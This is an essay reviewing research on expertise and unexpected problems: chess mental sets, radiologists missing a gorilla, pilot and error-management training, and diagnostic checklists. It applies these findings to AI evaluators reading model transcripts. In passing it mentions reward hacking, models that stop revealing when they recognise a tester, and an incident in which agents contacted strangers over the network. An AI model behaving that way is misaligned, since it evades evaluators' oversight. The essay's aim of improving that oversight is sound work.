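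What counts as normal also varies from one system to another. In a study of nuclear power plants that Klein and colleagues cite, some equipment was always out of order, and many repairs had to wait until the plant shut down. Operators could interpret their displays only if they knew which faults were already present. Similarly, an evaluator needs to know how the model being tested usually behaves with the tools it has, and which test environments have known bugs. Experience with an earlier model provides only part of that knowledge.

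This knowledge can also mislead. Studies of nuclear plants and steel mills found that operators held on to an explanation that had been reasonable at the start of an emergency, even as contrary evidence came in. Often the person who found the real problem had just arrived. Newcomers had not spent the past hour defending the first explanation, and they could see all the later data at once. They were also trained staff who knew what normal operation looked like, so the finding supports giving a puzzling transcript to a second experienced evaluator. It is not evidence that someone with no knowledge of models would do as well.

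Klein and colleagues also hypothesize that people who receive a computer's assessment of a situation will detect problems later than people who assess it themselves. If they are right, evaluators who read only automated summaries of transcripts may never learn what normal behaviour looks like.

### The trouble with success stories

One of the nurses cared for a large newborn whose pallor, sweating and shakiness suggested low blood sugar. A quick test gave an acceptable result. She didn't believe it and repeated the test several times, each time suspecting a faulty strip or her own mistake. Finally she asked for a laboratory test, which gave a reading of 25, far below the critical level of 45.

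She was right, so the story seems to show expertise outperforming a bad instrument. If the laboratory had reported 70, her behaviour would look like a refusal to accept repeated measurements, and she probably would not have chosen it as a memorable incident. The interviews provide no count of such false alarms.

Hindsight may also have distorted the fire officers' accounts. An officer who knows that the floor collapsed may remember the heat and the silence as more ominous than they seemed at the time. Most of the incidents were less than a year old, and people generally report unusual events more accurately than routine ones. Still, Klein and colleagues acknowledge the risk of distortion and treat the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as accurate records.

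### Reactor crews in a simulator

A simulator avoids some of these problems, because the researchers choose the emergency each crew faces and nobody has to rely on memory. For *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) filmed crews from two American nuclear plants in 38 simulated emergencies. Some crews faced a leak from the reactor's cooling system into a connected low-pressure system. Others lost the equipment that normally carries heat away from the reactor.

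Operators in an emergency follow highly prescriptive written procedures. The researchers found several instances in which the procedures did not fully address a problem, and crews handled it by working out what was happening in the plant and planning a response. This fits Hatano and Inagaki's claim that understanding why a procedure works is valuable when the procedure doesn't cover the situation. It also suggests that an evaluation team with a thorough test protocol still needs people who can tell when the protocol doesn't fit the case.

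The emergencies were closer to a known mechanism in a new setting than to a failure that fits no existing category. Engineers had designed them, and the operators already knew about leaks and cooling. Alarms also alerted the crews to the trouble, whereas evaluators often have to discover it themselves. Trials with airline pilots share the advantage of using a known, controlled event, and some also compare different kinds of training.

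### A team that became faster and more flexible

Schwartz and colleagues warned that efficiency can crowd out flexibility. Paletz, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *Reuse and Recycle*, looked at whether a whole team could gain both. They studied a team of more than 100 scientists who planned the daily work of two NASA rovers on Mars in 2004. Over the first 90 Martian days, the time set aside for planning a day's work fell from 8.5 hours to between 2 and 2.5 hours. The task did not get easier, since the rovers had about a third less power in the second half.

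The researchers used 132 days of planning files. They measured routine expertise by how many old instructions the scientists reused each day, which averaged 36, and novelty by the number of new instructions, which averaged 19. They measured adaptive expertise by the spread in the ages of the reused instructions, reasoning that a team drawing on both old and recent work was choosing instructions to suit the situation. Routine and adaptive expertise both rose over time, while novelty showed no trend. None of the three measures predicted the others.

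The measure of adaptive expertise is questionable because the spread in the ages of reused instructions has to start small and has more room to grow as the archive ages. On the fifth day, for example, nobody can reuse an instruction more than four days old. Paletz and colleagues reply that random selection would have produced about twice the spread they observed. That is good evidence that the scientists chose deliberately, but it doesn't show how much of the increase came from learning. Planning a rover's day is also a different task from noticing that something has gone wrong.

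Still, the team became much faster without relying on a fixed routine, and it worked in conditions like those Hatano and Inagaki recommend. The landscape kept changing, and scientists and engineers had taught each other about their work before the mission began. An earlier analysis of the team's meetings found that the scientists expressed less uncertainty about planning as they got to know the rovers, but their expressed uncertainty when interpreting data from Mars stayed about the same. Evaluators might likewise master their testing tools within months and still find each new model puzzling.

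### A disease nobody had described

The recognition of AIDS in 1981 matches an unprecedented failure much better, because the disease had no name, no test and no known cause. Part of the early warning came from Sandra Ford, a technician at the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) who handled orders for rarely used drugs. One was pentamidine, which treated a pneumonia that almost never affected people with healthy immune systems. The drug was unlicensed, so American doctors had to get it from the CDC and explain whom it was for. Most requests were for patients with an obvious reason for weak immunity, such as cancer treatment. In early 1981 Ford began to see orders, including repeat orders, for young men with no such reason, and she alerted her superiors.

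Doctors were also noticing the pattern in their patients. On 5 June 1981 the CDC's *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report* described five young gay men in Los Angeles with Pneumocystis pneumonia, two of whom had died. The report called the cases unusual and suggested that a common exposure might have damaged the men's immunity. Researchers did not isolate the virus responsible until 1983. As with the basement fire, people detected the problem well before they could explain it, but this time no existing category fit.

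Ford knew what normal orders looked like, so she could see that these were odd without needing to understand immunology. She also saw requests from across the country, while an individual doctor might see only one or two baffling patients. The order records also helped CDC investigators check that the pattern was new rather than long overlooked. But describing the disease and tracing how it spread required physicians and epidemiologists.

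This is a single famous success, with no count of the odd orders that led to no discovery. Still, it suggests that position can matter as much as individual skill. Similarly, the first alert in AISI's July 2026 incident came from staff watching general network traffic, not from anyone studying the agents. A developer could create a position like Ford's by having one person read the unexplained oddities that all its testing teams report, including those each team considers too minor to pursue.

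## Experiments on experts given unfamiliar problems

In an experiment, the researcher knows the answer, gives everyone the same problem and counts who gets it right. This can show how often experts miss things, which interviews can't, because nobody knows what the interviewed experts missed. Psychologists have run such experiments with consultants, chess players, radiologists and others. They found that expertise sometimes helps with an unfamiliar problem and sometimes gets in the way, and they have some idea of when each happens. But in most of the experiments, the researchers tell people that there is a problem to solve, whereas evaluators have to discover that for themselves.

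### Consultants and restaurant managers

In *Deep Processing and Expertise*, Barnett and Koslowski (1997) asked four groups how they would handle a series of challenges at an imaginary restaurant. The groups were restaurant managers, general business consultants, professors of philosophy or social science, and undergraduates not studying business. Each person answered open-ended what-if questions in a one-to-one interview. The researchers scored the answers for good solutions and for reasoning about causes, which they call deep processing.

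Barnett and Koslowski's *Adaptive expertise* (2002) compares consultants, restaurant managers and undergraduates on questions about the major challenges a restaurant typically faces. The consultants had no direct restaurant experience, but they reasoned more about causes than the managers did and gave better answers. Barnett and Koslowski traced this advantage to work experience and ruled out other factors, such as education. Their explanation is that long experience brings understanding only if it varies in ways that expose causes. A consultant who has watched a price rise help one business and ruin another has to ask what made the difference, whereas a manager who has always run the same restaurant may never need to.

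This makes Hatano and Inagaki's point about variation more specific. By the same logic, an evaluator may learn more from testing five models trained in different ways than from testing five versions of one model.

The consultants reasoned less impressively about rare events, such as the outbreak of a war. Their causal reasoning dropped more than that of the other groups, though it had also started at a higher level. Barnett and Koslowski take the drop as evidence that the consultants were not simply more intelligent, since greater intelligence should have helped with rare events too. People who did reason about causes still tended to give better answers about rare events, so the difficulty seems to have been in starting to reason that way. Barnett and Koslowski argue that people use their capacity for causal reasoning only when a new problem shares causal concepts with their past experience.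 If so, evaluators would be at a disadvantage when facing a failure that fits no known category, unless its causes are more familiar than its appearance.

The professors had no special knowledge of business, yet they reasoned more causally than the undergraduates and gave better answers. Barnett and Koslowski suggest that the professors had practice with messy questions of cause and effect, and knew enough about restaurants from everyday life to apply it. People learn much less from everyday life about how developers train language models, so a philosopher who joined an evaluation team would probably have to learn that first.

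The consultants and managers weren't randomly assigned to their careers, so the two groups may have differed before they started work. Answering hypothetical questions about someone else's business is also close to what consultants do for a living, whereas managers may show their skill mainly during a busy shift.

### Psychologists outside their speciality

In *How experts solve a novel problem in experimental design*, Schraagen (1993) studied people who knew how to investigate but knew little about the subject. Participants imagined that the maker of Coca-Cola wanted to know what people taste when they drink it, compared with Pepsi and another brand, and thought aloud while designing a study to find out. Some were psychologists who specialised in the senses, and others were psychologists from different areas who regularly designed experiments, but not about taste.

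The psychologists from other areas approached the task like experts. They divided it into smaller problems, solved these in a definite order, and used general knowledge about experiments to fill gaps. But their designs were considerably worse than the specialists' designs. Schraagen concludes that experts working in an unfamiliar area keep the form of their reasoning, but its content is worse.

In the invented notes-file case, a good experimenter who knew little about AI testing would probably change one thing at a time and keep careful records, but she might never think to check whether the machine resets between runs.

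Investigative skill can also go unseen when people know too little about the subject. In an earlier experiment, chemists working on a problem outside their field did no better than undergraduates. They may have had the relevant skills but lacked the facts needed to use them. The professors in the restaurant study did better than undergraduates, perhaps because everyone knows something about restaurants. These results fit Schwartz and colleagues' view that general problem-solving skill achieves little without subject knowledge, though a modest amount may be enough.

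### How a good solution hides a better one

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins gave people puzzles about measuring water with jugs. The first five all had the same solution. The next two could be solved the same way, but also had a simpler solution, which more than 80% of the participants missed. The old method did not work on a final puzzle, and 64% failed to solve it, compared with 5% of people who had not done the first five. Psychologists call this tendency to stick with a familiar method a mental set, or the Einstellung effect.

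Luchins's participants had only a few minutes' experience. In *Inflexibility of experts* (2008), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet tested whether real experts make the same mistake. They gave 34 strong chess players unlimited time to find the shortest win in a position with two winning lines. One line took five moves and ended in smothered mate, a famous pattern in which a player sacrifices the queen so that the opponent's own pieces block the king's escape. The other was less familiar and took three moves.

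Every player saw smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter win. All six grandmasters found the three-move win, but only two of the 11 masters and none of the 11 candidate masters did. The researchers then moved one piece so that smothered mate no longer worked, and showed this version to everyone who had failed. All of them found the three-move win, which rules out the explanation that it was too hard for them.

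To measure the size of the effect, Bilalić and colleagues gave the version without smothered mate to 24 weaker players. They also repeated the comparison with 36 other experts and a new set of positions, this time asking for the best move. The table shows the share of players who found the better solution. For the new positions, it gives the average over the four harder ones.

| Players | Standard deviations above the average player | Familiar solution available? | Found three-move win | Found best move in new positions |
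|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 5.5 | Yes | 100% | 92% (with international masters) |
| International masters | 5 | Yes | 50% | 92% (with grandmasters) |
| Masters | 4 | Yes | 18% | 69% |
| Candidate masters | 3 | Yes | 0% | 35% |
| Class A | 2 | No | 63% | 91% |
| Class B | 1 | No | 13% | 66% |
| Class C | 0 | No | 0% | 47% |

Masters who could see the familiar solution did about as well as Class B players who could not. Seeing it lowered the masters' performance by about three standard deviations of skill, a gap at which the weaker player would almost never win a game. The comparison between candidate masters and Class C players provides little information in the first position, because both groups scored zero, but it is more informative in the new positions.

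Twelve strong players who looked at both solutions to the first position overestimated how many candidate masters would find the shorter one, predicting 59%. Evaluation teams may similarly overestimate what their colleagues would catch, especially once they have seen the answer.

### Looking for alternatives without seeing them

The players who failed to find the shorter win spent about as long looking for it as those who succeeded, typically between seven and ten seconds. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet) describes a follow-up that recorded players' eye movements as they searched. A new group of candidate masters said they were looking for alternatives, but their eyes stayed mostly on the squares involved in smothered mate. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the first idea directs attention towards information that fits it, without the person realising.

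This adds to the data-frame theory, which describes questioning a frame as a step people choose to take, because these players sincerely believed they were taking that step when they were not. If evaluators work the same way, asking a tester whether she considered other explanations is a weak check, because she could honestly answer yes even if she hadn't.

Removing the familiar solution helped much more than trying to look past it. An evaluator could imitate this by supposing that the notes file is not documentation and asking what else it could be. The experiments did not test this approach. Even after smothered mate became impossible, players who had already seen it took 78 seconds on average to find the three-move win, compared with 37 seconds for a comparable group who had never seen it. This is another reason to pass a puzzling transcript to a second reader who has not heard the first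 explanation.

The effect also depends on how good the first idea is. In a later eye-tracking experiment, experts and novices who chose a good but inferior familiar move kept looking at it throughout. When the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it. People mainly get stuck on answers that work, such as "the agent is documenting its work", which explains the file well enough that the reader can stop there.

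### The case for more expertise

The strongest chess players resisted the familiar solution best, so the results don't support the simple claim that experts are inflexible. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that "the way to avoid inflexibility is not less expertise but more."

One objection is that the strongest players had probably met the less familiar solutions more often, so the problem was less new to them. In the second set of positions, grandmasters and international masters often saw the best move immediately, without noticing the tempting one first, which their knowledge explains without any special flexibility. But they also did better than candidate masters when they started with another move. In the three positions where some players saw the best move at once, grandmasters and international masters who missed it at first found it later in 11 of 12 cases, compared with 11 of 32 for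 candidate masters.

In a third experiment, Bilalić and colleagues tried to reduce the difference in familiarity by testing 12 specialists in one line of play. A standard plan worked in the first position. In the second, it failed because of a single detail, which all the specialists knew about. The third position contained the same detail, but other small changes made the plan work again. Four of the five grandmasters found the plan there, and none of the seven weaker players did. Most players thought of it and rejected it. The best players were also unhappy with the alternatives, so they went back and examined it more closely.

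Evaluators can make the same mistake with a rule for dismissing alarms. Suppose a team learns that odd network traffic is harmless when an agent is downloading tools. Months later, an agent is downloading tools but also contacting strangers. Because the downloads are familiar, the team dismisses traffic that now matters.

Unlike evaluators, however, the grandmasters could work out where each plan led and judge whether the resulting position was good, because the rules of chess never change and everyone agrees on what winning means. Chess players also get clear results from thousands of games, and their ratings show who has reached the highest level. A manager can't easily tell which evaluators correspond to grandmasters and which to candidate masters, and this matters because only the grandmasters reliably avoided the first trap. Advice to seek more expertise is sound in a known field, but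 it is hard to follow when nobody has had the chance to become an expert in the failure concerned.

### Changed rules and misleading knowledge

If expertise depends on stable rules, changing the rules should hurt experts most. Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg tested this in 1989 by having bridge experts and novices play a modified version of the game against a computer. Changes in how things looked hurt the novices more, while changes to the game's deeper structure hurt the experts more, supposedly because their practised methods were hard to switch off. The experts still outperformed the novices in the modified game, but by a smaller margin.

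These results suggest that an experienced evaluator would adjust more easily to a new way of displaying transcripts than to models that no longer mention when they recognise a tester.

*Expertise as mental set* (Wiley, 1998) tested experts on a task further from their field. In three experiments, people solved word puzzles in which they had to find a word associated with several others. Some puzzles suggested a wrong answer to people who knew baseball. For example, the word "plate" might make a fan think of home plate when the solution has to do with crockery. People who knew more about baseball did worse on these puzzles.

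Bilalić and colleagues object that neither experiment tested experts in their own area of expertise. Bridge with new rules is a new game, and knowing baseball does not make anyone an expert at word puzzles. The objection is a fair defence of experts in general, but it is less reassuring for evaluators, because an unprecedented failure may also fall outside their expertise, and nobody will tell them when it does.

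Surprising findings like this also need to be replicated. In 1995 Heiko Hecht and Dennis Proffitt reported that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water's surface in a tilted container. A better-controlled study two years later found that people with more experience handling liquids did better.

### The gorilla in the lung scan

All these participants knew they had a puzzle to solve. Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) tested whether experts would notice something they had not been told to look for. They asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancer. The last set contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, and more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it.

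The researchers also tested 25 people with no medical training, and all 25 missed the gorilla, though people often retell the experiment as a story about the blindness of experts. The radiologists were much better than the untrained group at finding nodules. In *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) conclude that the experiment gives no clear evidence about expertise in either direction, because only four of the 49 participants noticed the gorilla. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something unexpected but fully visible while attending to something else.

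Later gorilla studies are inconclusive. When 51 chiropractic students looked at X-rays, nine of the 26 in their fourth year noticed one of the more visible gorillas, compared with one of the 25 in their second year. But the students viewed the images as a group, and the images included three gorillas, so anyone who spotted the first could look for the others. In a much larger online survey, only 34 of 699 anaesthesiologists and trainees reported a gorilla's head in a chest X-ray, and experience made little difference.

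Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, found a case where experts did worse than novices. They asked 40 fingerprint analysts and 40 novices to compare six pairs of prints, and hid a gorilla in the last pair. For half the participants, the gorilla was small and near the edge of a print. Six of 20 analysts and four of 20 novices noticed it, a difference too small to mean much. For the other half, the gorilla was large, covered nearly the whole print and looked like thickened ridges. Only two of 20 analysts noticed it, compared with nine of 20 novices, although the analysts spent about twice as long on the images.

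Thick ridges usually mean only that somebody pressed harder, so analysts learn to ignore them. This helps them compare prints, which they did correctly 93% of the time, compared with 69% for novices. Robson and Tangen therefore regard missing the gorilla as a sign of skill. The result is somewhat fragile, because the difference was not statistically significant when they counted only people who mentioned the gorilla during the comparison. The analysts were also about 20 years older on average, but if age alone explained the result, there should have been a similar gap with the small gorilla.

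Experienced evaluators would likewise find a new failure hardest to see when it looks like the wordy comments and harmless detours that fill most transcripts. But the experiment did not measure the novices' false-alarm rate, meaning how many harmless smudges they would have reported if asked to flag anything odd.

A gorilla is also irrelevant to the job, unlike a serious AI failure. Experience seems to help more when the unexpected thing matters. In a simulated traffic stop, about 58% of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with a third of experienced officers. But when 50 radiologists searched chest scans for nodules, 33 failed to report a large breast mass in the final scan, and years of experience did not predict who noticed it.

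### Why an unannounced problem is different

The evidence favours people who understand causes and have worked in varied settings, provided they know enough about the subject and somebody else has posed the problem. It gives no reason to replace experienced evaluators with novices, because experts in chess, bridge, radiology and fingerprint matching were better than novices at the task itself, even where a familiar idea hindered them.

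But participants who are given a problem can skip the first step of recognition, which is noticing that the problem exists. The consultants were told that a war had broken out, and the chess players were told that a shorter win might exist. Telling people what to look for can make a large difference. In a study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions, which Hults and colleagues cite, specialists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60.

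Noticing something unexpected may depend on different mental processes from searching for something expected. Tests of memory and attention predict how well people do on many search tasks, but a review of 74 samples found little sign that they predict who will notice something unexpected. If so, employers can't find people who are good at this by choosing applicants with high scores, and a hiring exercise that begins "this transcript contains a flaw" measures a different skill from the one the job requires.

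People's tasks also affect what they notice. In one experiment, surgeons and trainees watched a video of an operation with a swab left at the edge of the picture. Only 3 of the 39 who had to count the movements of two instruments noticed the swab, compared with 16 of the 34 who simply watched. Scoring transcripts against a checklist is a little like counting those movements. A team could have some readers read without scoring, or ask a second person with a different task to read the same transcripts, which is close to a remedy Hults and colleagues propose for medicine.

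Evaluators know that models can fail in new ways, so they are better prepared than the radiologists shown a gorilla, but they don't have the specific question that helped the radiologists looking for brain lesions. The missed breast mass may be the closest match, since radiologists know that part of their job is to report whatever else they find. Researchers can surprise each participant only once, because anyone who has seen one gorilla will look for the next. This limits the evidence on unannounced problems, but it also suggests how training might help. Hults and colleagues doubt that training improves the ability to notice truly unexpected things, but they think it might change how people search, so that fewer things are unexpected.

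## Trials of training for unexpected events

Nobody can rehearse a failure that has never happened, but training might still help if what people learn from one set of problems carries over to others. Researchers have tested this with pilots, office workers, schoolchildren and doctors. Some kinds of training clearly helped people deal with unfamiliar versions of what they had practised. It is much less certain that training helps with problems unrelated to the practice, partly because few trials tested this.

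### Emergencies with and without warning

*Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees* (2025) reports that fatal airline accidents fell from 40 per million flights in 1959 to 0.14 in recent years, and attributes much of the drop to training. Better aircraft must have helped too. But pilots still sometimes mishandle emergencies they have trained for. In 2009 Colgan Air Flight 3407 stalled over New York State, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Pilots learn to lower the nose in a stall to regain speed, but the crew pulled back on the controls, overriding an automatic safety system, and the plane crashed.

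One possible reason for such mistakes is that pilots in training usually know which emergency is coming. Steve Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested this in a 2013 study, described in *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). They gave 18 working Boeing 747 pilots simulated emergencies, presented either as in training or without warning. The pilots performed well when an emergency was presented in the usual way, but less well when it surprised them.

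Pilots already had a standard response to each of these emergencies, so surprise alone can make a known problem harder to handle. Similarly, an evaluator who has practised finding reward hacking only in exercises labelled "reward hacking" may miss it in an ordinary transcript.

### Practice without knowing what will go wrong

If predictable practice is part of the problem, less predictable practice should help. A 2018 trial at Delft University of Technology tested this with 20 airline pilots, who flew a simulated twin-propeller plane that was largely unfamiliar to them. The training covered uneven thrust, which makes the plane turn and roll when one engine fails. The pilot can counter this with the rudder and other control surfaces, but these are too weak below about 80 knots, and adding power then makes the plane harder to control.

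Each pilot flew 14 practice runs with an engine or rudder failure, about half an hour of flying in total. Ten knew beforehand what would fail and how to respond, and repeated one kind of run several times before moving to the next. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong. They had to work out the fault themselves, then received an explanation, flew one more run of that kind and switched to a different one. The researchers also varied the wind and the timing of the failure for this group.

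In the main test, one engine slowly lost power during take-off from a new airport, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised with each fault separately, but nobody had taught them how to land with both. They could land by keeping their speed up or by descending steeply with little power. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four in the predictable group lost control in the air. Three in that group added power when they started to lose control, which made things worse.

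During practice, the varied group had been slower to identify faults, so a trainer who judged the two methods by practice results would have chosen the less effective one. The researchers think having to make sense of each fault gave these pilots a better frame for how power, speed and controls affect one another. This supports Hatano and Inagaki's view that variation helps people understand why a procedure works.

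The varied practice clearly helped pilots deal with the problem, but it was not clear that it made them quicker to notice it. Both groups took a little over 20 seconds to name the engine failure in the test. The varied group named the rudder failure sooner on average, but only 12 of the 20 pilots named it at all, too few to show a reliable difference.

The trial also included a fault unrelated to the training, which resembles the evaluator's problem more closely. Shortly before the main test, the airspeed indicator began to read further and further below the true speed. Pilots with varied practice took 118 seconds on average to identify the fault and the others took 136, a difference that could easily be chance in groups this small. The researchers expected no difference, because they had included the fault to check that the groups were equally able. Still, the result gives no sign that varied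 practice with engines and rudders produced a general ability to handle the unexpected.

The study's main test came soon after practice, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasts. The researchers also moved three pilots between groups to balance experience, so the assignment was not fully random. A gap of nine landings to two is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study was small, and a larger trial might well find a smaller gap.

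*Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* distinguishes surprise, which comes from events that are rare or hard to explain, from startle, which comes from events that are sudden, loud or threatening. The Delft pilots reported more surprise than startle, so startle explains little of the result. This makes the trial somewhat more relevant to evaluators, since a strange transcript can confuse them but seldom startles them.

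### Learning by making mistakes

Error management training gives people even less guidance than the Delft pilots had. A trainer teaching a word processor, for example, explains the program's basic structure and functions, then sets difficult tasks without saying how to do them. Trainees soon make mistakes, which she has told them to expect. She repeats slogans such as "The more errors you make, the more you learn!" and reminds them to think about each error, but does not help them fix it. In the usual alternative, trainees follow step-by-step instructions designed to prevent mistakes.

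Keith and Frese, in *Effectiveness of Error Management Training*, a 2008 meta-analysis, combined 24 studies with 2,183 participants. They measured the benefit as

$$d = \frac{\text{mean score after error training} - \text{mean score after other training}}{\text{standard deviation of scores}}$$

Error training had an overall effect of 0.44, so the average person who received it did better than about 67% of the comparison group. The effect was only 0.20 on test tasks similar to the practice tasks, but it was 0.80 on tasks that required a new solution, where the average person with error training did better than about 79% of the comparison group. The four studies that measured performance during training found no benefit at that stage, so trainers who rely on practice scores could misjudge this method too.

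Much of the benefit seems to come from letting people explore. Error training had an effect of 0.58 compared with step-by-step instruction, but only 0.19 compared with free exploration without the encouraging slogans. In *Integrating Errors into the Training Process*, Heimbeck, Frese and colleagues compared all three methods in an experiment where 87 people learned to use a spreadsheet program. Exploration with encouragement worked best.

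Keith and Frese, in *Self-Regulation in Error Management Training*, found support for two explanations of why the method works. Trainees learn to control their frustration and to plan, check and revise their own approach. Neither skill is specific to word processors, so both might help an evaluator who is struggling to reproduce a strange output. But 21 of the 24 studies in the meta-analysis taught people to use software or search databases, and the other three used a computerised decision task. None measured performance on the job.

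Error training also depends on people finding out that they have made an error. In studies where the task gave clear feedback, the effect was 0.56. Where feedback was unclear, it was 0.19 and could have been zero, although the difference between the two groups fell just short of statistical significance. The worst result came from a database-search task, where people trained in error management did 0.73 standard deviations worse than people with guided training. A searcher sees a list of records but may not be able to tell whether it is good. Evaluators seldom hear about the flaws they miss, so they would probably need a trainer who knows where the flaws are and reveals them afterwards.

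People can also learn from others' errors. Keith and Frese describe an experiment in which trainee firefighters studied stories based on real fires. One group read stories in which the officer in charge made mistakes, such as underestimating the resources needed, while the other read only success stories. The group that read about mistakes then identified more problems in new stories. Among the studies of error training, this one has the task closest to reading transcripts for faults, and its result suggests that evaluators should study failed evaluations as well as successful ones.

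### Attempting a problem before the lesson

Teachers can also use failure by setting a problem before teaching students how to solve it. Kapur and Roll (2023), in *Productive Failure*, explain the method with a lesson on standard deviation, a measure of how much a set of numbers varies. In a traditional lesson, the teacher explains the idea and the formula, and students then use them to solve problems. In productive failure, students first try to invent their own measures of variation, often in groups, and usually fail to find a fully satisfactory one. The teacher then compares their attempts, shows what each one misses and explains the standard method.

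A 2021 meta-analysis of 53 studies compared the two orders. Students who tried the problem first scored 0.36 standard deviations higher on tests of understanding and transfer, and about the same on carrying out procedures. After correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results, the researchers estimated an effect of 0.87. Such corrections normally lower an estimate, so 0.36 seems the safer figure.

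The method did not work for everyone. Children in grades 2 to 5 and students learning general skills, such as how to test one variable at a time, did slightly better when the lesson came first. One explanation is that students practising a general skill may not realise when they have failed. A student who changes two things at once still gets a result, and may be satisfied with it. Like the findings on error training, this suggests that people learn from failure only if they can recognise it or somebody points it out.

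A manager could therefore ask new evaluators to predict how a training reward will change a model's behaviour, then explain what happened. But teaching them directly how to run a controlled comparison would probably be better. Both suggestions are extrapolations, since nearly three quarters of the comparisons in the meta-analysis were about mathematics or physics. The newsletter post *productive failure* discusses a 2025 paper in which Suriyaarachchi, Denny and Nanayakkara examined the method for beginners learning Python and noted that research on it in computing education is still at an early stage.

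### Knowing about bias or knowing the disease

Medicine offers a test of whether general or specific training does more to prevent errors. Doctors sometimes choose a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind, perhaps after seeing a similar patient that morning, which psychologists call availability bias. General training teaches doctors about such biases and how to guard against them, while specific training teaches them which findings distinguish one disease from another.

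General courses on cognitive bias have a poor record of reducing diagnostic errors. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, report that the courses made doctors more aware of bias but did not reduce errors in the studies that measured errors. A recent review, *Teaching common cognitive biases and associated errors in veterinary neurologic diagnosis*, also concludes that many methods of reducing bias have little or no effect on accuracy.

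Some doctors read the evidence more favourably. Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, calls it mixed but says that it tends to show a benefit "over a variety of outcome measures". The choice of measure matters because it is easier to make people aware of bias than to make them more accurate. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a trial in which mental health professionals who had learned about cognitive errors made fewer mistakes in diagnosing bipolar disorder in children. In another trial, medical students who had learned strategies against bias made as many errors as before. The successful course concentrated on a single disorder, so it may have been closer to specific training than a general course is.

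Mamede and colleagues tested specific training in a three-stage trial with 91 junior doctors in eight Brazilian hospitals. Half of the written cases involved chronic diarrhoea and half involved jaundice.

1. Each doctor spent two hours on cases from one of the two sets. For every case, they listed the findings for and against each possible diagnosis and picked out those that best separated the diseases. They then compared their answers with tables that experts had filled in.
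2. A week later, in what looked like a separate study, each doctor read several cases that already had a diagnosis. One was either inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhoea, or viral hepatitis, which causes jaundice. The researchers put it there to plant that disease in the doctor's mind.
3. Everyone then diagnosed the same six new cases. Three looked like inflammatory bowel disease and three looked like hepatitis, but all six were something else.

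On the cases that resembled the planted disease, doctors who had trained on that set scored 0.40 out of 1, and the others scored 0.24. The others also wrongly answered with the planted disease twice as often. On the remaining cases, which the planted disease did not bias, the trained doctors scored 0.36 and the others 0.41, a difference that could be chance. The training protected doctors from a misleading example but did not make them better at diagnosis overall.

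A doctor who knows about availability bias may pause and reconsider, but this won't help her much if she doesn't know what distinguishes coeliac disease from inflammatory bowel disease. The chess players caught in a mental set had a similar problem when they looked for alternatives. Knowing the distinguishing findings gives a doctor something definite to look for.

Doctors in the comparison group did the same exercise in weighing evidence, but with the other set of diseases. If the exercise had taught a general habit of careful reasoning, it should have protected them too, but a week later the planted disease still misled them. The trial did not include a bias course, so the claim that specific training works better than such a course rests on comparing different studies.

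This is discouraging for anyone training evaluators to recognize unprecedented failures, because nobody can teach the distinguishing features of a failure that nobody has described. But evaluators can learn in detail what ordinary behaviour looks like. In the invented case of the notes file, an evaluator who knew what documentation normally contains could reject the innocent explanation before she had a better one.

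### When the answer is not on the list

A checklist is an easier way to give people specific knowledge. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) tested two aids with 90 medical students in Berlin. Each student diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath, choosing from 30 medical tests. One group worked without help. Another had to write down every diagnosis they considered and rank them at the end. A third did the same but also had a list of 17 possible diagnoses. For half the patients, the list left out the correct diagnosis, and the students knew this could happen.

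| Aid | Correct diagnoses | Average confidence (10 to 100) | Average time per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| Instruction to write down and rank alternatives | 53% | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
| Same instruction, plus a list containing the answer | 75% | 73 | 3 min 52 s |
| Same instruction, plus a list without the answer | 43% | 68 | 4 min 20 s |

The general instruction did not reliably change accuracy. The list helped a great deal when it contained the answer. When it didn't, students given the list did no better than those without help, and perhaps slightly worse. Yet they were more confident, even though they had ordered no more tests.

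A list of known failure modes could have the same effect on evaluators. It would help them catch the failures on the list, but if they found none of those, they might be reassured about a model with an unlisted failure. The missing diagnoses in the experiment included familiar ones such as pneumonia, which students could still think of themselves, but evaluators could not do that with a failure nobody has described.

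General prompts sometimes help. Mamede and colleagues note that in some trials, doctors made fewer errors when researchers told them, while they were making a diagnosis, to review their first answer and the evidence against it. A reminder during diagnosis may work better than a course taken months earlier, but the doctor must still know enough to recognise evidence against her answer.

### How new the tests were

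Two recent studies in medical education are at least as limited as the older trials. *Visual cueing and adaptive learning for teaching thyroid eye disease diagnostic assessment*, a 2026 pilot trial, randomly assigned 45 eye doctors in training to one of three methods, including one that directed their attention to the important signs. It tested them immediately and again two weeks later, but on the disease they had just studied. In *The Misdiagnosis Tracker*, a 2025 study, 65 medical students analysed diagnostic errors and the biases behind them. The researchers followed a single cohort, so they could not separate the method's effect from that of ordinary practice.

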